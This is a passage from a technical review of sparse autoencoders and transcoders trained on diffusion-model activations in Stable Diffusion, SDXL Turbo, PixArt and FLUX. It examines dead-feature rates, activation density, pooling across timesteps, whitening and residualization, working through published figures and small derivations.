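*Revelio* trains a separate SAE for each layer and timestep it studies. Photographs from existing datasets are passed through the diffusion model with an empty prompt, and the activations are averaged over positions, so each SAE gets one vector per photograph. The SAEs use TopK with $k = 32$ and an expansion factor of 64, which gives 81,920 features for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 73,728 for DiT, a diffusion transformer. The stated loss is the reconstruction error, with no auxiliary term. The paper doesn't report the fraction of features that are dead or the activation densities.

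A large share of these features probably fire rarely or never. One of the main datasets, Oxford-IIIT Pet, has about 7,400 photographs of 37 breeds of cats and dogs. With 32 active features per photograph, one pass through the dataset gives about 237,000 activations, or fewer than three per feature. Under 30% of the features could fire on ten or more photographs, however the activations were distributed. Later passes with fresh noise might activate a few more features, but they would use the same photographs.

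The interpretability tests in *Revelio* cover only the most strongly activating features. GPT-4o classified each of 100 features, based on its top ten photographs, as one of three levels of detail or as "no patterns". It labeled 1% of features "no patterns" in three U-Net layers and 2% in a fourth. But 100 features are only about 0.1% of the dictionary, and the researchers warn that the answers are noisy and depend heavily on the prompt.

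The paper's preferred measure is the standard deviation of the class labels among the ten photographs that activate a feature most strongly, averaged over the top 1,000 features. For the pet photographs, the average is between 8.6 and 9.9 in the four U-Net layers. If the labels are simply the numbers 1 to 37, ten random photographs would score about 10, so most of these features separate breeds only slightly better than chance. They may respond to pose or background instead, which this measure can't detect. The results are much better on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. The averages there are between 25 and 36, while random photographs would score over 250.

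*Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025) also trains time-specific SAEs to follow how concepts develop while an image forms, which single-step models cannot show.

### Dictionaries for the bottleneck

Researchers often make semantic edits to images by changing the activations at the bottleneck of a diffusion U-Net, which are often called the h-space. *HSpace Sparse Autoencoders*, a NeurIPS 2024 workshop paper by Ijishakin, Ang and colleagues, reports that changing a single SAE feature at a single timestep meaningfully changes the image, which shows that some features are both live and useful. The abstract doesn't give $k$, the dictionary size or the dead rate, so we can't estimate from it how common such features are.

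In *CASL*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) return to ReLU and the L1 penalty. Their diffusion models generate faces, churches or dogs without text prompts, and the bottleneck is an 8 by 8 grid with 512 numbers at each position. The main text gives a default expansion factor of 128, which makes 65,536 features, but the appendix gives 32.

The paper also gives two conflicting accounts of the training data. According to the main text, the activations come from 50 timesteps between 999 and 500, where 999 is almost pure noise. The appendix describes training at one fixed timestep, but it also mentions a learned input that identifies the timestep to the SAE. It is therefore doubtful that these are single-timestep dictionaries.

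He and colleagues report no dead rate. Their sparsity measure is the dimension activation ratio (DAR), the share of features whose average activation is above a threshold $\tau$:

$$\text{DAR} = \frac{\#\{\, j : \bar{z}_j > \tau \,\}}{K}.$$

Here $K$ is the number of features, $\bar{z}_j$ is the average activation of feature $j$ over all samples, and the numerator is the number of features whose average exceeds $\tau$. The appendix uses $\tau = 0.01$.

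The DAR depends on each feature's average activation, so it measures neither how many features are dead nor how often features fire. Suppose a feature for eyeglasses fires with strength 2 on 0.4% of samples. Its average activation is 0.008, which is below the threshold even though the feature works well. A feature that fires with strength 0.02 on every sample has an average of 0.02 and counts as active, although it carries almost no information. The paper treats a lower DAR as better, but a dictionary in which every feature is dead would get zero, the best possible score.

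The following table adds the number of features above the threshold, calculated from the published percentages for CelebA-HQ, a dataset of celebrity faces.

| Expansion factor | Features | DAR | Features above the threshold | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8,192 | 6.32% | about 520 | 0.0927 |
| 32 | 16,384 | 3.54% | about 580 | 0.0539 |
| 64 | 32,768 | 1.87% | about 610 | 0.0319 |
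| 128 | 65,536 | 1.08% | about 710 | 0.0191 |
| 256 | 131,072 | 0.70% | about 920 | 0.0094 |
| 512 | 262,144 | 0.39% | about 1,020 | 0.0056 |

The dictionary grows by a factor of 32, but the number of features above the threshold only doubles. Over 250,000 features in the largest dictionary are below it, and we can't determine from the DAR how many of them are dead and how many are merely rare or weak.

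The reconstruction error falls to about a sixteenth over the same range. This may be because the features below the threshold contribute a good deal, or partly because activations are shrunk less in the larger dictionaries. The penalty is the average activation over all features, so with a fixed $\lambda$, doubling the dictionary halves the penalty on each unit of activation.

Results for FFHQ, another dataset of faces, are harder to interpret. With 65,536 features, the DAR falls steadily from 2.72% to 1.80% as $\lambda$ rises from 0.5 to 8, then jumps to 4.81% at $\lambda = 16$ and drops to 1.72% at 32. The mean squared error also rises twelvefold between $\lambda = 8$ and 16, while the cosine similarity between the original and reconstructed vectors drops only from 0.993 to 0.987. Strong shrinkage could explain the mismatch, because it shortens a vector without changing its direction much,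 but the published error could also be a misprint.

Dead features matter less for how He and colleagues use their dictionaries. They train a linear map for each concept, such as smiling, and keep the features with the largest weights, so unused features mostly waste memory. Classifiers trained on the selected features distinguish smiling from non-smiling faces with 67.1% accuracy using one feature and 99.3% using 16, where guessing would give 50%. Even the best single feature found with supervision captures only part of the concept.

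### Why the SDXL Turbo features may have stayed alive

Surkov and colleagues don't explain why they found no dead features, so any explanation is an inference from their training setup.

The amount of data per feature is one likely reason. At $k = 10$, each of the 5,120 features fires an average of 750,000 times in a single pass through the training set, compared with fewer than three times in the pet-photograph example. The 1.5 million prompts also cover a wide range of subjects, so training should fairly easily give each of a modest number of features something to represent.

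The auxiliary loss and tied initialisation probably also helped, since OpenAI's researchers credited this combination with most of their reduction in dead features. With $k_{\text{aux}} = 256$, the auxiliary loss can select up to 5% of the dictionary on every sample. If no more than 256 features are dead, all of them are candidates for revival on each sample, although those with negative pre-activations still receive no gradient.

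Training on block updates may be a third advantage. A block's output includes everything earlier blocks passed along, and subtracting the block's input removes this inherited part, including any component that is nearly the same for all samples. Removing a large constant component should help because it can keep a feature's pre-activation negative on every sample. However, the block could also add a constant component of its own. The paper doesn't report the average update, so the size of this effect is unknown.

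The initial value of the offset $b_{\text{pre}}$ could matter for the same reason, but the paper doesn't give that value. According to the README of the released code, Surkov and colleagues based their SAE component on OpenAI's sparse_autoencoder repository. OpenAI's recipe starts the offset at the geometric median of a data sample, a kind of average that is less sensitive to outliers than the mean. If the SDXL Turbo code kept this step, training began with roughly centred activations, but the README doesn't confirm that it did.

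The published runs can't separate these causes, because they all use block updates and the auxiliary loss. They do show that the absence of dead features is fairly robust to sparsity. Language-model researchers saw more dead features at low $k$, but these runs produced none even at $k = 5$ with 5,120 features. The reconstruction table stops at an expansion factor of 4, so it doesn't show whether dictionaries as large as those in *Revelio* or *CASL* would also have no dead features under the same training method. Retraining one block's SAE twice, once without the auxiliary loss and once on the block's full output, would show how much each choice contributes.

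## Pooling many timesteps and positions in a U-Net, 2025–2026

A single dictionary for all 50 timesteps of Stable Diffusion 1.5 has to cover very different stages of denoising. Cywiński and Deja trained two such dictionaries to remove unwanted objects and styles from generated images. Only one had dead features at the end of training.

### Two dictionaries for all 50 timesteps

The dictionaries were trained on activations from two blocks in the up-sampling path. Cywiński and Deja chose these blocks by bypassing each cross-attention block in turn and checking how the images changed. Bypassing up.1.1 damaged objects the most, and bypassing up.1.2 removed the style almost entirely.

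Both SAEs have 20,480 features and use BatchTopK with $k = 32$. Each block's training set has about 1.04 billion vectors, or 255,000 batches of 4,096. The training runs differ in length:

| | up.1.1 (objects) | up.1.2 (styles) |
|---|---|---|
| Passes through the data | 5 | 10 |
| Training steps | about 1.3 million | about 2.6 million |
| Time on one GPU | 27 h 40 min | 59 h 1 min |
| Explained variance | 81.9% | 80.2% |
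| Dead features at the end | some | none |

The paper shows the feature densities only as plots and gives no percentage for the dead features in up.1.1. When selecting features to switch off, the researchers exclude dead ones and any whose firing frequency is above the 99th percentile. The percentile cutoff excludes the densest 1%, or about 205 features, regardless of how dense they are.

We can't tell from these two runs why only one dictionary had dead features, because both the block and the length of training differ. The longer run gave the auxiliary loss another 1.3 million steps to revive features, which might be the whole explanation. The activations at up.1.2 may also keep more features alive. Training up.1.1 for ten passes would be a cleaner test than counting dead features halfway through the longer run, because the learning rate follows a linear schedule and would not yet have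 reached its final value at the halfway point.

A shortage of samples is an unlikely cause. A feature of average density fires about 1.6 million times in one pass, twice as often as in the SDXL Turbo dictionaries with $k = 10$, which had no dead features. But these samples come from far fewer images, about 4 per feature compared with 293 for SDXL Turbo. The 81,600 prompts are style variations on 1,600 descriptions, and further passes reuse the same images. This lack of variety could have left some features with nothing to represent, but it can't explain the difference between the blocks, which share the same prompts.

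The strength of the auxiliary loss is also uncertain. Cywiński and Deja set $k_{\text{aux}}$ to a power of two close to $n/2$, where $n$ is their symbol for the number of features. Taken literally, this gives 8,192, so the loss could train up to 40% of the dictionary on every sample. If they meant half the length of the activation vector, the value would be 512, as in OpenAI's recipe.

### How timestep and position become variance

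Activation vectors can have different averages at different timesteps and positions. The following derivation, which doesn't come from any of these papers, shows how this affects a pooled dictionary. It needs only the law of total variance, which splits the variance of a mixed population into the variance within groups and the variance between their averages.

Write the activation vector at timestep $t$ and position $s$ as

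$$x_{t,s} = \mu + u_t + v_s + c.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average over all samples, $u_t$ is the timestep's offset from that average, and $v_s$ is the position's offset. Both sets of offsets average to zero. The remainder $c$ is the content, which differs from image to image and averages to zero at every timestep and position. (If a position's offset changes over time, an extra term would be needed, and it would add variance in the same way.)

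Every image contributes each combination of timestep and position once, so the cross terms cancel. With $T$ timesteps and $P$ positions, the total variance is

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert x - \mu \rVert^2 = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \lVert u_t \rVert^2 + \frac{1}{P}\sum_s \lVert v_s \rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\lVert c \rVert^2 .$$

The SAE's learned offset $b_{\text{pre}}$ can absorb $\mu$, because $\mu$ is the same for every sample. It can't absorb $u_t$ or $v_s$, so the SAE has to either reconstruct them with features or leave them as reconstruction error. If $u_t$ and $v_s$ are large, training will favour features that reconstruct them, although they contain no information about what is in the picture.

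Explained variance can be misleading when timesteps are pooled. Suppose each sample is a single number whose average is 3 in half of the timesteps and −3 in the others, and differences in image content add a variance of 1. The total variance is $9 + 1 = 10$. Two features, one for each half, would explain 90% of it without distinguishing any image's content from another's.

The same problem could affect the 81.9% explained variance for up.1.1. If the offsets made up 40% of the variance and the SAE reconstructed them perfectly, it would explain only about 70% of the variance due to content, since $(0.819 - 0.4)/0.6 \approx 0.70$. The 40% is hypothetical, but the real figure would be easy to calculate by averaging the activations over images at each timestep and position.

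The timestep and position offsets could be large even though the up.1.1 and up.1.2 dictionaries have very few features that fire very often. Each set of offsets averages to zero, so the timestep offsets span at most 49 dimensions and the position offsets at most 255. One feature for each of these 304 dimensions would take up only 1.5% of a dictionary with 20,480 features.

The effect on dead features is less direct. Because the timestep offsets average to zero, if they lower a feature's pre-activation at some timesteps, they must raise it at others. The same holds for positions. A feature can still die if other features are always selected over it, since features that point along the offset at a given timestep are more likely to be selected there. When a batch mixes timesteps, BatchTopK can also select more features at timesteps with larger activations, which would make content features that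 matter mainly at the other timesteps fire less often.

### What pooled density leaves out

Suppose a feature fires at every position in 5 of the 50 timesteps and never in the others. Its pooled density is 10%, but its density within those 5 timesteps is 100%. The feature therefore marks a stage of denoising. A feature for open sky that fires on a tenth of positions at every timestep would have the same pooled density.

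Ten features of the first kind could cover all 50 timesteps, with one active at a time. That feature would take up one of the 32 active features allowed per vector, or about 3%, which is a small share. If only 8 were allowed, it would take up 12.5%. An SAE trained on a single timestep could store the same offset in $b_{\text{pre}}$ and use no active features for it.

The density of a feature that fires at positions along the border of the grid depends on the grid's size. A 16 by 16 grid has 60 border positions out of 256, so the feature's density is 23%. It would be 44% on an 8 by 8 grid and 6% on a 64 by 64 grid. With a cut-off of 10%, the feature would count as dense in some parts of a U-Net but not in others. If it fired along the border of the 16 by 16 grid during only 5 of the 50 timesteps, its density would be 2.3% and it would not count as dense.

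Pooling also makes short-lived content features look rarer than they are. If a feature for eyelashes fires on 0.2% of the vectors in the last 5 of 50 timesteps and nowhere else, its pooled density is 0.02%. So the pooled histogram can have more features at both ends than the histogram for any single timestep.

Reporting each feature's density separately for each timestep, and mapping where the feature fires, would resolve most of this ambiguity. Cywiński and Deja already calculate every feature's average activation at each timestep when they choose which features to remove, so this should take little extra work.

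### Evidence that activations encode position

SDXL Turbo doesn't explicitly label a vector's position in the grid, so Surkov and colleagues trained their linear classifiers as a quick check. Their near-perfect accuracy shows that the network encodes position anyway. One likely source is the convolutions, which pad the edge of the grid with zeros and so treat border positions differently from the rest.

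The classifiers use each block's input rather than its update, so some of the position information may never reach the team's SAEs. Cywiński and Deja place their SAE between one block and the next, where it also receives whatever the block passed along from earlier layers. The classifier result may be more relevant to their dictionaries, even though it comes from a different model. The result also doesn't show how much variance position accounts for, because a linear classifier can use a direction with very little variance if there is little noise along it.

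Cywiński and Deja found more direct evidence of uneven feature use. An average of 32 active features per vector gives 8,192 activations per 16 by 16 grid, but many grids have considerably more or fewer. BatchTopK assigns more features to the centre of the grid and fewer to the background. They attribute this to the photographs used to train Stable Diffusion. Subjects do tend to be in the middle of a picture, so image content could explain this pattern entirely. The corners also have many active features, which is harder to explain by content and fits better with position features or edge effects.

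### Separate dictionaries for each timestep

Training a separate SAE on each timestep, as in *Revelio*, removes timestep offsets because $b_{\text{pre}}$ can absorb $u_t$ along with the overall average. *Revelio* also averages over positions, which removes the position offsets because they sum to zero.

Yeung and colleagues record activations only from the run with a text prompt. They do this because, they say, such activations were shown to give interpretable features in another paper that uses time-specific SAEs, *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* by Berk Tinaz, Zalan Fabian and Mahdi Soltanolkotabi.

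When each timestep has its own dictionary, feature 200 at one timestep has no built-in connection to feature 200 at the next, so researchers have to match features before they can follow a concept over time. An object that stays in the picture throughout denoising, such as a harp, also needs a separate feature in every dictionary. A pooled dictionary can use the same harp feature at all timesteps and learn it from many more samples. This should work well if features carry over between steps, as they seem to in SDXL Turbo.

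### Removing what the previous timestep predicts

Yeung and colleagues tried to keep one dictionary without making it relearn the same information at every timestep. Their method, residualization, uses activations from the bottleneck of Stable Diffusion 1.5, where the grid is 8 by 8:

1. They record a cross-attention layer's update at six timesteps, ten steps apart.
2. At each timestep, they subtract the average from each of the 1,280 numbers in the vector and divide by its standard deviation.
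3. For each pair of neighbouring timesteps, they fit a linear map that predicts the later vector from the earlier one. All images and positions share this map.
4. They keep the vector from the first timestep but replace the other five with the prediction errors, called residuals.
5. They join the six parts into one vector of 7,680 numbers, normalise each part again, and train a BatchTopK SAE on the result.

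In symbols, if $\tilde{x}_i$ is the normalised vector at timestep $i$, the residual is

$$r_i = \tilde{x}_i - (W_i\,\tilde{x}_{i-1} + b_i).$$

For example, suppose one number in the vector takes the values 2.0, 1.8 and 2.5 at three timesteps, and the linear map multiplies the previous value by 0.9. The predictions for the second and third timesteps are 1.8 and 1.62, so the residuals are 0 and 0.88. The SAE receives $(2.0,\ 0,\ 0.88)$ and doesn't have to reconstruct the second value.

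The researchers run this calculation in reverse to see what a feature does to the original activations. A feature that adds 1 at the first timestep and nothing later would contribute 1, 0.9 and 0.81 to the activations over the first three timesteps. Early features therefore persist by default, and later residuals contain new changes.

Step 2 removes the timestep offsets. The position offsets remain in the first part of the vector, because the averages combine all positions. They should be smaller in the later parts, since an offset that stays the same over time is easy to predict from the previous timestep.

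The main dictionary has 3,840 features, half as many as the input vector has dimensions. Relative to its input, it is far smaller than Cywiński and Deja's dictionary, so even a low dead rate would be little evidence of whether a large pooled dictionary could avoid dead features.

### Comparison with shared and separate dictionaries

Yeung and colleagues compare four designs with the same total number of features. One joins the activations into a trajectory without residualization. Another trains a separate 640-feature SAE on each timestep's residuals. A third, the shared dictionary, pools vectors from all six timesteps and encodes each one separately, as Cywiński and Deja do.

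As part of the comparison, the researchers tested whether the features show when the prompt changed. They switched it at one of four points during generation, and a classifier had to identify the point from the change in feature activations. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Design | Active features per trajectory | Explained variance, activations | Explained variance, residuals | Correct switch point |
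|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residualized trajectory | 50 | 46.7% | 31.1% | 44.6% |
| Trajectory without residualization | 50 | 58.1% | 18.5% | 31.2% |
| Separate residualized SAEs | 60 | 44.0% | 33.3% | 63.0% |
| Shared dictionary | 48 | 52.6% | 20.2% | 34.7% |

Residualization makes the reconstruction of the original activations worse but captures more of what is new at each timestep. The two designs without it mainly capture what stays the same across timesteps, and this shared part accounts for most of the variance. The shared dictionary has to activate a persistent feature again at every timestep, while a trajectory SAE can activate it once for all six. This may be why the trajectory SAE without residualization explains more variance than the shared dictionary with almost the same number of active features.

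The separate SAEs were much better at identifying the switch point. But when the classifier could use only five features, their advantage over the residualized trajectory SAE shrank to 2.5 percentage points, which is within the margin of error.

The shared dictionary was trained on vectors already normalised at each timestep, which removed their timestep offsets, so this comparison does not test pooling raw activations. A dictionary trained on raw activations might do worse, or the offsets might be too small to matter.

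The May 2026 version of the paper ranked the designs differently for reconstruction, with the residualized SAEs ahead. It calculated each residualized reconstruction by applying the linear map to the true activations from the previous timestep and adding the SAE's estimate of the residual. Much of the reconstruction therefore came from the linear map, which explains from about 37% to over 80% of the variance, depending on the pair of timesteps. An SAE whose features were all dead would have scored about as well as the map alone. The revised version probably ranks the designs differently because it reconstructs the activations from the features alone, the method described for its additional experiment on a diffusion transformer.

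The May version also measured overall explained variance against the average over all timesteps. Every design adds each timestep's average back when it reverses the normalisation, so this measure would count the differences between those averages as explained even if an SAE had no active features. The May version's separate figures for each timestep avoid this because they use that timestep's own average.

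Image editing separated the designs less clearly. On 296 prompt pairs from Surkov and colleagues' benchmark, the team compared edits that changed the original image by the same amount, an LPIPS distance of 0.25. The residualized trajectory SAE increased CLIP similarity to the new prompt by 0.337, compared with 0.204 for the shared dictionary, 0.251 for a dictionary trained only on the first timestep, and 0.319 for an edit without any dictionary. Among the methods at their default sparsity, the residualized SAE clearly beat only the shared dictionary.

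### Dead, dense and late features in the residualized dictionaries

Yeung and colleagues report no dead rates or density distributions for any of these designs. In the May version, training used 50,000 images, or 3.2 million trajectories. With 3,200 features and 50 active per trajectory, features fire an average of 50,000 times per pass through the data, and training ran for 30 passes. Many dead features would be surprising with this much data and such a small dictionary, but the average doesn't rule them out.

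The 2,000-example window for counting a feature as dead may not apply to every design. The May version gives a window of 2,000 training steps for another baseline, which assigns groups of features to timesteps. With 256 trajectories per step, that would be 512,000 examples.

Larger dictionaries did worse at identifying when the prompt changed. With 50 active features, the classifier's accuracy fell from 50.9% for a dictionary of 1,920 residualized features to 34.6% for one of 15,360. The classifier seems a likelier cause of this decline than dead or very rare features. It had only 1,160 examples and received more inputs as the dictionary grew. When it used only five features, its accuracy fell only from 39.6% for the dictionary of 3,840 features to 38.6% for the one of 15,360.

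The clearest sign of uninterpretable features comes from the end of denoising. To choose examples for the paper, Yeung and colleagues ranked features by a fixed rule and kept eight that mostly act in the last two transitions between timesteps. For each feature, they found the six images, out of 10,000 new ones, that activated it most strongly. Only one feature's six images shared an object, necklaces on display busts. The other seven features might still respond to a texture or a colour, since the comparison covered only objects.

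The same rule considers only features that fire on 5% to 35% of positions. In describing the rule, the researchers don't specify whether they measured this density before or after BatchTopK. If they measured it after, even the lower limit is nearly four times the dictionary's average of 1.3%, and some of the examples could count as dense.

Six of the eight late features also have most of their activation on the border of the grid. A feature spread evenly over an 8 by 8 grid would have 44% of its activation there. But across the whole dictionary, the residualized features are no more concentrated on the border than those of the trajectory SAE without residualization.

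Late features may be hard to name because late denoising makes few changes that a person would notice. The prompt-switching experiment supports this, since switching the prompt at the last of the four points hardly altered the picture, even in the examples that changed most. The 90th-percentile LPIPS distance in the edited area was 0.04 for that switch, compared with 0.63 for the earliest.

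## Rates across the layers of diffusion transformers, 2025–2026

A diffusion transformer keeps the same grid and vector length in every layer, so a feature's activation density can be compared directly across layers, unlike in a U-Net, where it can depend on the resolution. The figures from four groups give only a patchy picture of whether features die more often in early or late layers, although the constant shape should make this easy to see. The largest difference among the figures, between over 99% dead features and under 30%, comes from rescaling one model's activations.

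### The residual stream and AdaLN

Each layer of a transformer computes an update for every position and adds it to that position's vector. This running total is called the residual stream. It runs through dozens of layers in a diffusion transformer, whereas changes of resolution interrupt it in a U-Net. Researchers can train an SAE on the residual stream or on a single layer's update.

Three of the four groups work on FLUX.1, a text-to-image model with 12 billion parameters and vectors of length 3,072. Its first 19 blocks, numbered 0 to 18, are double-stream blocks. They keep image positions and prompt tokens in separate streams, each with its own weights, which exchange information only through joint attention. The remaining 38 blocks process both together. The schnell version can make an image in one step, while the dev version needs 20 or more.

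The timestep enters through adaptive layer normalisation (AdaLN). If $F$ is an attention or feed-forward sublayer, the stream changes as follows:

$$x \;\leftarrow\; x + g_t \odot F\big(\text{LN}(x)\odot(1+s_t)+h_t\big).$$

LN subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. The scale $s_t$, the shift $h_t$ and the gate $g_t$ depend on the timestep and, in Flux, on a summary of the prompt. $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry.

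AdaLN applies the same scale, shift and gate at every position, so it can give all the vectors at one timestep a common offset, which a pooled dictionary then has to reconstruct. It also allows a few coordinates of the residual stream to grow far larger than the rest, because each sublayer can rescale its input to compensate. An SAE trained on the raw stream has no such correction, so the squared error pushes it to fit the largest coordinates first.

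### An SAE on the update of block 18

Surkov and colleagues added an experiment on Flux schnell to their work on SDXL Turbo. They chose layer 18 because its activations had larger norms than those of other layers, and because it appeared influential in layer-removal, activation-patching and simple steering experiments. Their layer 18 has a separate image stream, so it must be the last double-stream block.

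The SAE has 12,288 features with $k = 20$ and takes the block's update as input, as in the U-Net experiments. The training data come from 1 million prompts at a single timestep. The team kept a random 10% of the positions in each 64 by 64 grid, or 410 vectors, which gives about 410 million vectors. A feature with the average density of 0.16% fires about 670,000 times in one pass through the data.

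Sampling positions this way also makes the count of dead features more reliable. The usual window of 10 million vectors covers about 24,400 images, compared with 2,440 when using full grids. If training reads the vectors image by image, a working feature for something that appears in 1 in 10,000 images would look dead 9% of the time instead of 78%. The gain is smaller for features that fire at only one or two positions, because the sampling usually discards those positions.

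This Flux SAE has no reported dead rate, density or reconstruction figure. The statement that no dead features remained refers to the SDXL Turbo dictionaries. The Flux run used the same auxiliary loss and tied initialisation, but may not have had the same result.

Some of its features are certainly alive, since adding them changes pictures in recognisable ways, both in four-step schnell and in 25-step dev. To get good results, the researchers added the feature to the output of every block from 18 onwards. The residual stream carries each added vector forward, so the additions accumulate. If they covered all 38 single-stream blocks, the last block's output would contain 39 copies. The successful edits show that the direction affects the later blocks, but not that a single addition at block 18 would be enough.

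### Giving the SAE the timestep

Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2025), in *TIDE*, trained a separate SAE for each of the 28 layers of PixArt-α, a diffusion transformer with a single image stream. They added noise to captioned photographs instead of generating images from prompts, and their data cover many timesteps. The encoder first adjusts the activation vector to its timestep:

$$x_{\text{mod}} = x \odot (1 + \text{scale}_t) + \text{shift}_t .$$

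This is the same operation as in AdaLN, and training starts from the scales and shifts of the model's own AdaLN layers. If it removes the differences between timesteps, the dictionary needs fewer features to represent them.

The largest dictionaries have 73,728 features, 16 times the paper's stated $d$ of 4,608. The stated sparsity is 5%. If that means 5% of the dictionary, about 3,700 features are active on each vector, not far below the vector's 4,608 dimensions. The average feature would then be active about 30 times as often as in the Flux SAE of Surkov and colleagues, and a 10% cut-off for dense features would be only twice the average rate.

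Huang and colleagues tested the timestep adjustment both alone and combined with training on a random sixteenth of the positions. They used 80,000 image–caption pairs in every case and averaged the results over the 28 layers. The validation images come from a different distribution than the training images.

| Timestep adjustment | Positions used | Training error | Validation error | Validation cosine similarity |
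|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | all | 0.0033 | 0.0123 | 0.935 |
| Yes | all | 0.0031 | 0.0102 | 0.944 |
| No | 1 in 16 | 0.0025 | 0.0126 | 0.962 |
| Yes | 1 in 16 | 0.0025 | 0.0102 | 0.964 |

The adjustment lowers the validation error by 17% to 19% but hardly changes the training error. Sampling positions improves the cosine similarity more, perhaps because neighbouring vectors in an image are so alike that using all of them adds little. The errors are not divided by the variance of the activations, so they can't be converted into explained variance or compared with the Flux results.

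TIDE uses tied initialisation and periodically revives inactive features to reduce the number of dead features. The revival method could be resampling or something closer to an auxiliary loss. TIDE also uses a progressive sparsity schedule, which presumably lets many features fire at first and fewer later. More features would then receive gradients early in training, much as in Anthropic's April 2024 recipe. But tightening the limit can also create dead features, since those that were barely active enough to fire at first may stop firing.

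The comparison in the table varies the timestep adjustment and the sampling of positions, but it measures reconstruction and doesn't count dead features. It keeps the schedule, initialisation and revival step the same, so their effects on the dead rate remain unknown.

### The full residual stream of Flux

*Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* (Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues, 2025) reports a much less favourable result for TopK SAEs trained on Flux schnell. These SAEs were trained on the residual stream itself, mostly at double-stream block 18, but also at double-stream block 9 and single-stream blocks 9 and 18. Surkov and colleagues had used only the update to the residual stream. Most of the images were 256 by 256 pixels and were generated in a single step, and each SAE was trained on 30 million vectors.

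With ordinary training, over 99% of the features were dead, whether or not the loss included AuxK. Fewer than 1,000 features were alive, but they seemed interpretable. The SAEs could still explain more than 60% of the variance because most of it lay in the first few dozen principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, and a few hundred features were enough to cover those components.

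The remedy was to whiten the activations before training. The researchers estimated the principal components from the first few batches, rotated each vector to line up with them, and standardised every component:

$$\tilde{x} = \frac{W x}{\sigma} - \mu .$$

The rows of $W$ are the principal components, $\sigma$ gives the standard deviation along each component, and $\mu$ is the mean of the rescaled data. The steps are reversible, so the SAE's output can go back into the original stream.

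Suppose one component has a standard deviation of 100 and another has a standard deviation of 1. In the raw data, a typical error of 10% on the large component adds $10^2 = 100$ to the squared error, while leaving out the small component adds about 1. Eliminating the error on the large component therefore reduces the loss about a hundred times more than learning the small one. After whitening, the same 10% error adds only 0.01, while leaving out the small component still adds about 1, so a feature for the small component is now worth learning. The same imbalance may explain why AuxK made no difference, since the auxiliary loss weighs errors in the raw data in the same way.

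Whitening brought the dead rate below 30%. In a dictionary of 64,000 features, the size that Shabalin and colleagues used for their interpretability tests, that would leave at least 44,800 alive. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, without the rotation, performed about as well. This is consistent with their finding that the directions with most of the variance line up with individual coordinates, since rescaling each coordinate separately should then remove most of the imbalance.

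These rates are rough. Shabalin and colleagues describe dead features only as those that "activate rarely", without specifying a window, so "under 30%" could include features that a stricter definition would count as live. They don't give separate rates for the four blocks. They are also inconsistent about AuxK, since they describe training without an auxiliary loss but call AuxK helpful in a footnote, which refers to an appendix that discusses only software and speed. Still, the drop from over 99% to under 30% is too large to be noise under any plausible definition.

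The contrast with Surkov and colleagues at the same block is harder to interpret. They mention no normalisation and no trouble with dead features on Flux. Reading only the update may have helped them avoid the problem, as it may have in SDXL Turbo. But their dictionary was also about a fifth of the size, they trained on nearly 14 times as many vectors, and they did not publish the dead rate.

### Dictionaries of stored activations

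Shabalin and colleagues also tried a method in which features can't die in the usual way. Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA), introduced by Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed in 2025, builds its dictionary out of activation vectors from the data:

1. Take a batch of activation vectors and reconstruct each one from the entries stored so far.
2. Find the entries with gradient pursuit, a search that repeatedly picks the entry closest to the remaining error and readjusts the strengths of those already picked.
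3. If the final error is above a threshold, store the vector itself as a new entry.
4. Prune the dictionary to limit its size.

For example, suppose the dictionary holds only $(1, 0)$ and the threshold is a squared error of 1. The vector $(3, 0.3)$ is close to three times the stored entry and leaves an error of 0.09, so the dictionary stays the same. The vector $(1, 4)$ leaves an error of 16, so it becomes the second entry.

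ITDA has no encoder weights and no gradient training, so an entry can't get stuck inactive the way a learned feature can. An entry fires whenever the search selects it to match the part of an activation that the other entries don't capture. Each entry also perfectly matches at least the real activation it was taken from, whereas an SAE feature starts as a random direction and may never come to represent anything.

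An ITDA entry can still go unused, either because the program stored it for one odd image or because a later entry fits the same vectors better. Such an entry would count as dead over a fixed window, but it would fire again as soon as a similar vector appeared. Reviving it would be pointless because it still works. Deleting it saves space but makes the reconstruction worse if the odd image returns.

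Shabalin and colleagues don't report how many of their ITDA entries go unused. At similar dictionary sizes, ITDA generally reconstructed the activations of block 18 better than the SAEs did and scored about the same on automated interpretability. Dead features may account for part of the gap in reconstruction. If 30% of an SAE's features are dead, it has only 70 working features for every 100 entries in an ITDA dictionary of the same nominal size.

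ITDA also needs normalised activations, because on raw data errors in the few largest coordinates would mostly determine whether the threshold was exceeded. The team standardised the activations without the rotation. Three changes to the method brought no significant gain: limiting how many entries it could add early on, storing the leftover error instead of the whole vector, and merging entries by clustering after training.

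### A transcoder for each block and stream

*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) gives the most detailed figures by depth, for transcoders trained on Flux schnell. A transcoder has the same parts as an SAE, but it predicts a feed-forward sublayer's output from that sublayer's input instead of reconstructing its own input. Its features can die in the same way. The team trained 32 transcoders, one for each stream of blocks 0 to 15, each with 49,152 features. They also trained ordinary SAEs at blocks 6, 12 and 18, and found that transcoders gave a similar or slightly better reconstruction for the same number of active features.

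Each transcoder was trained on about 256 million vectors from all four timesteps, using ReLU and an L1 penalty. This combination left many early language-model dictionaries with dead or ultralow density features. The loss had no auxiliary term, though the encoder and decoder were tied at initialization.

The encoder learns about the timestep through feature-wise linear modulation (FiLM). A small network turns the timestep into a scale and a shift for each number in the input, just as in TIDE. Here both start at zero, because a random adjustment disrupted early training. Multiplying out the encoder shows what this does to the features:

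$$W_{\text{enc}}\big(x\odot(1+s_t)+h_t\big)+b_{\text{enc}} = W_{\text{enc}}\,\text{diag}(1+s_t)\,x + \big(W_{\text{enc}}h_t+b_{\text{enc}}\big).$$

In effect, every feature has a different bias at each timestep. For example, suppose one number in the input averages 6 with a standard deviation of 2 at the first step, and 2 with a standard deviation of 1 at the last. FiLM can subtract 6 from it at the first step, and double it and subtract 4 at the last. Both then average 0 with a standard deviation of 2, so a feature can respond to the same content at both steps with the same weights. A feature can also use the changing bias to fire at only one step. The decoder has no timestep input, so features still have to supply any part of the output that changes with the timestep.

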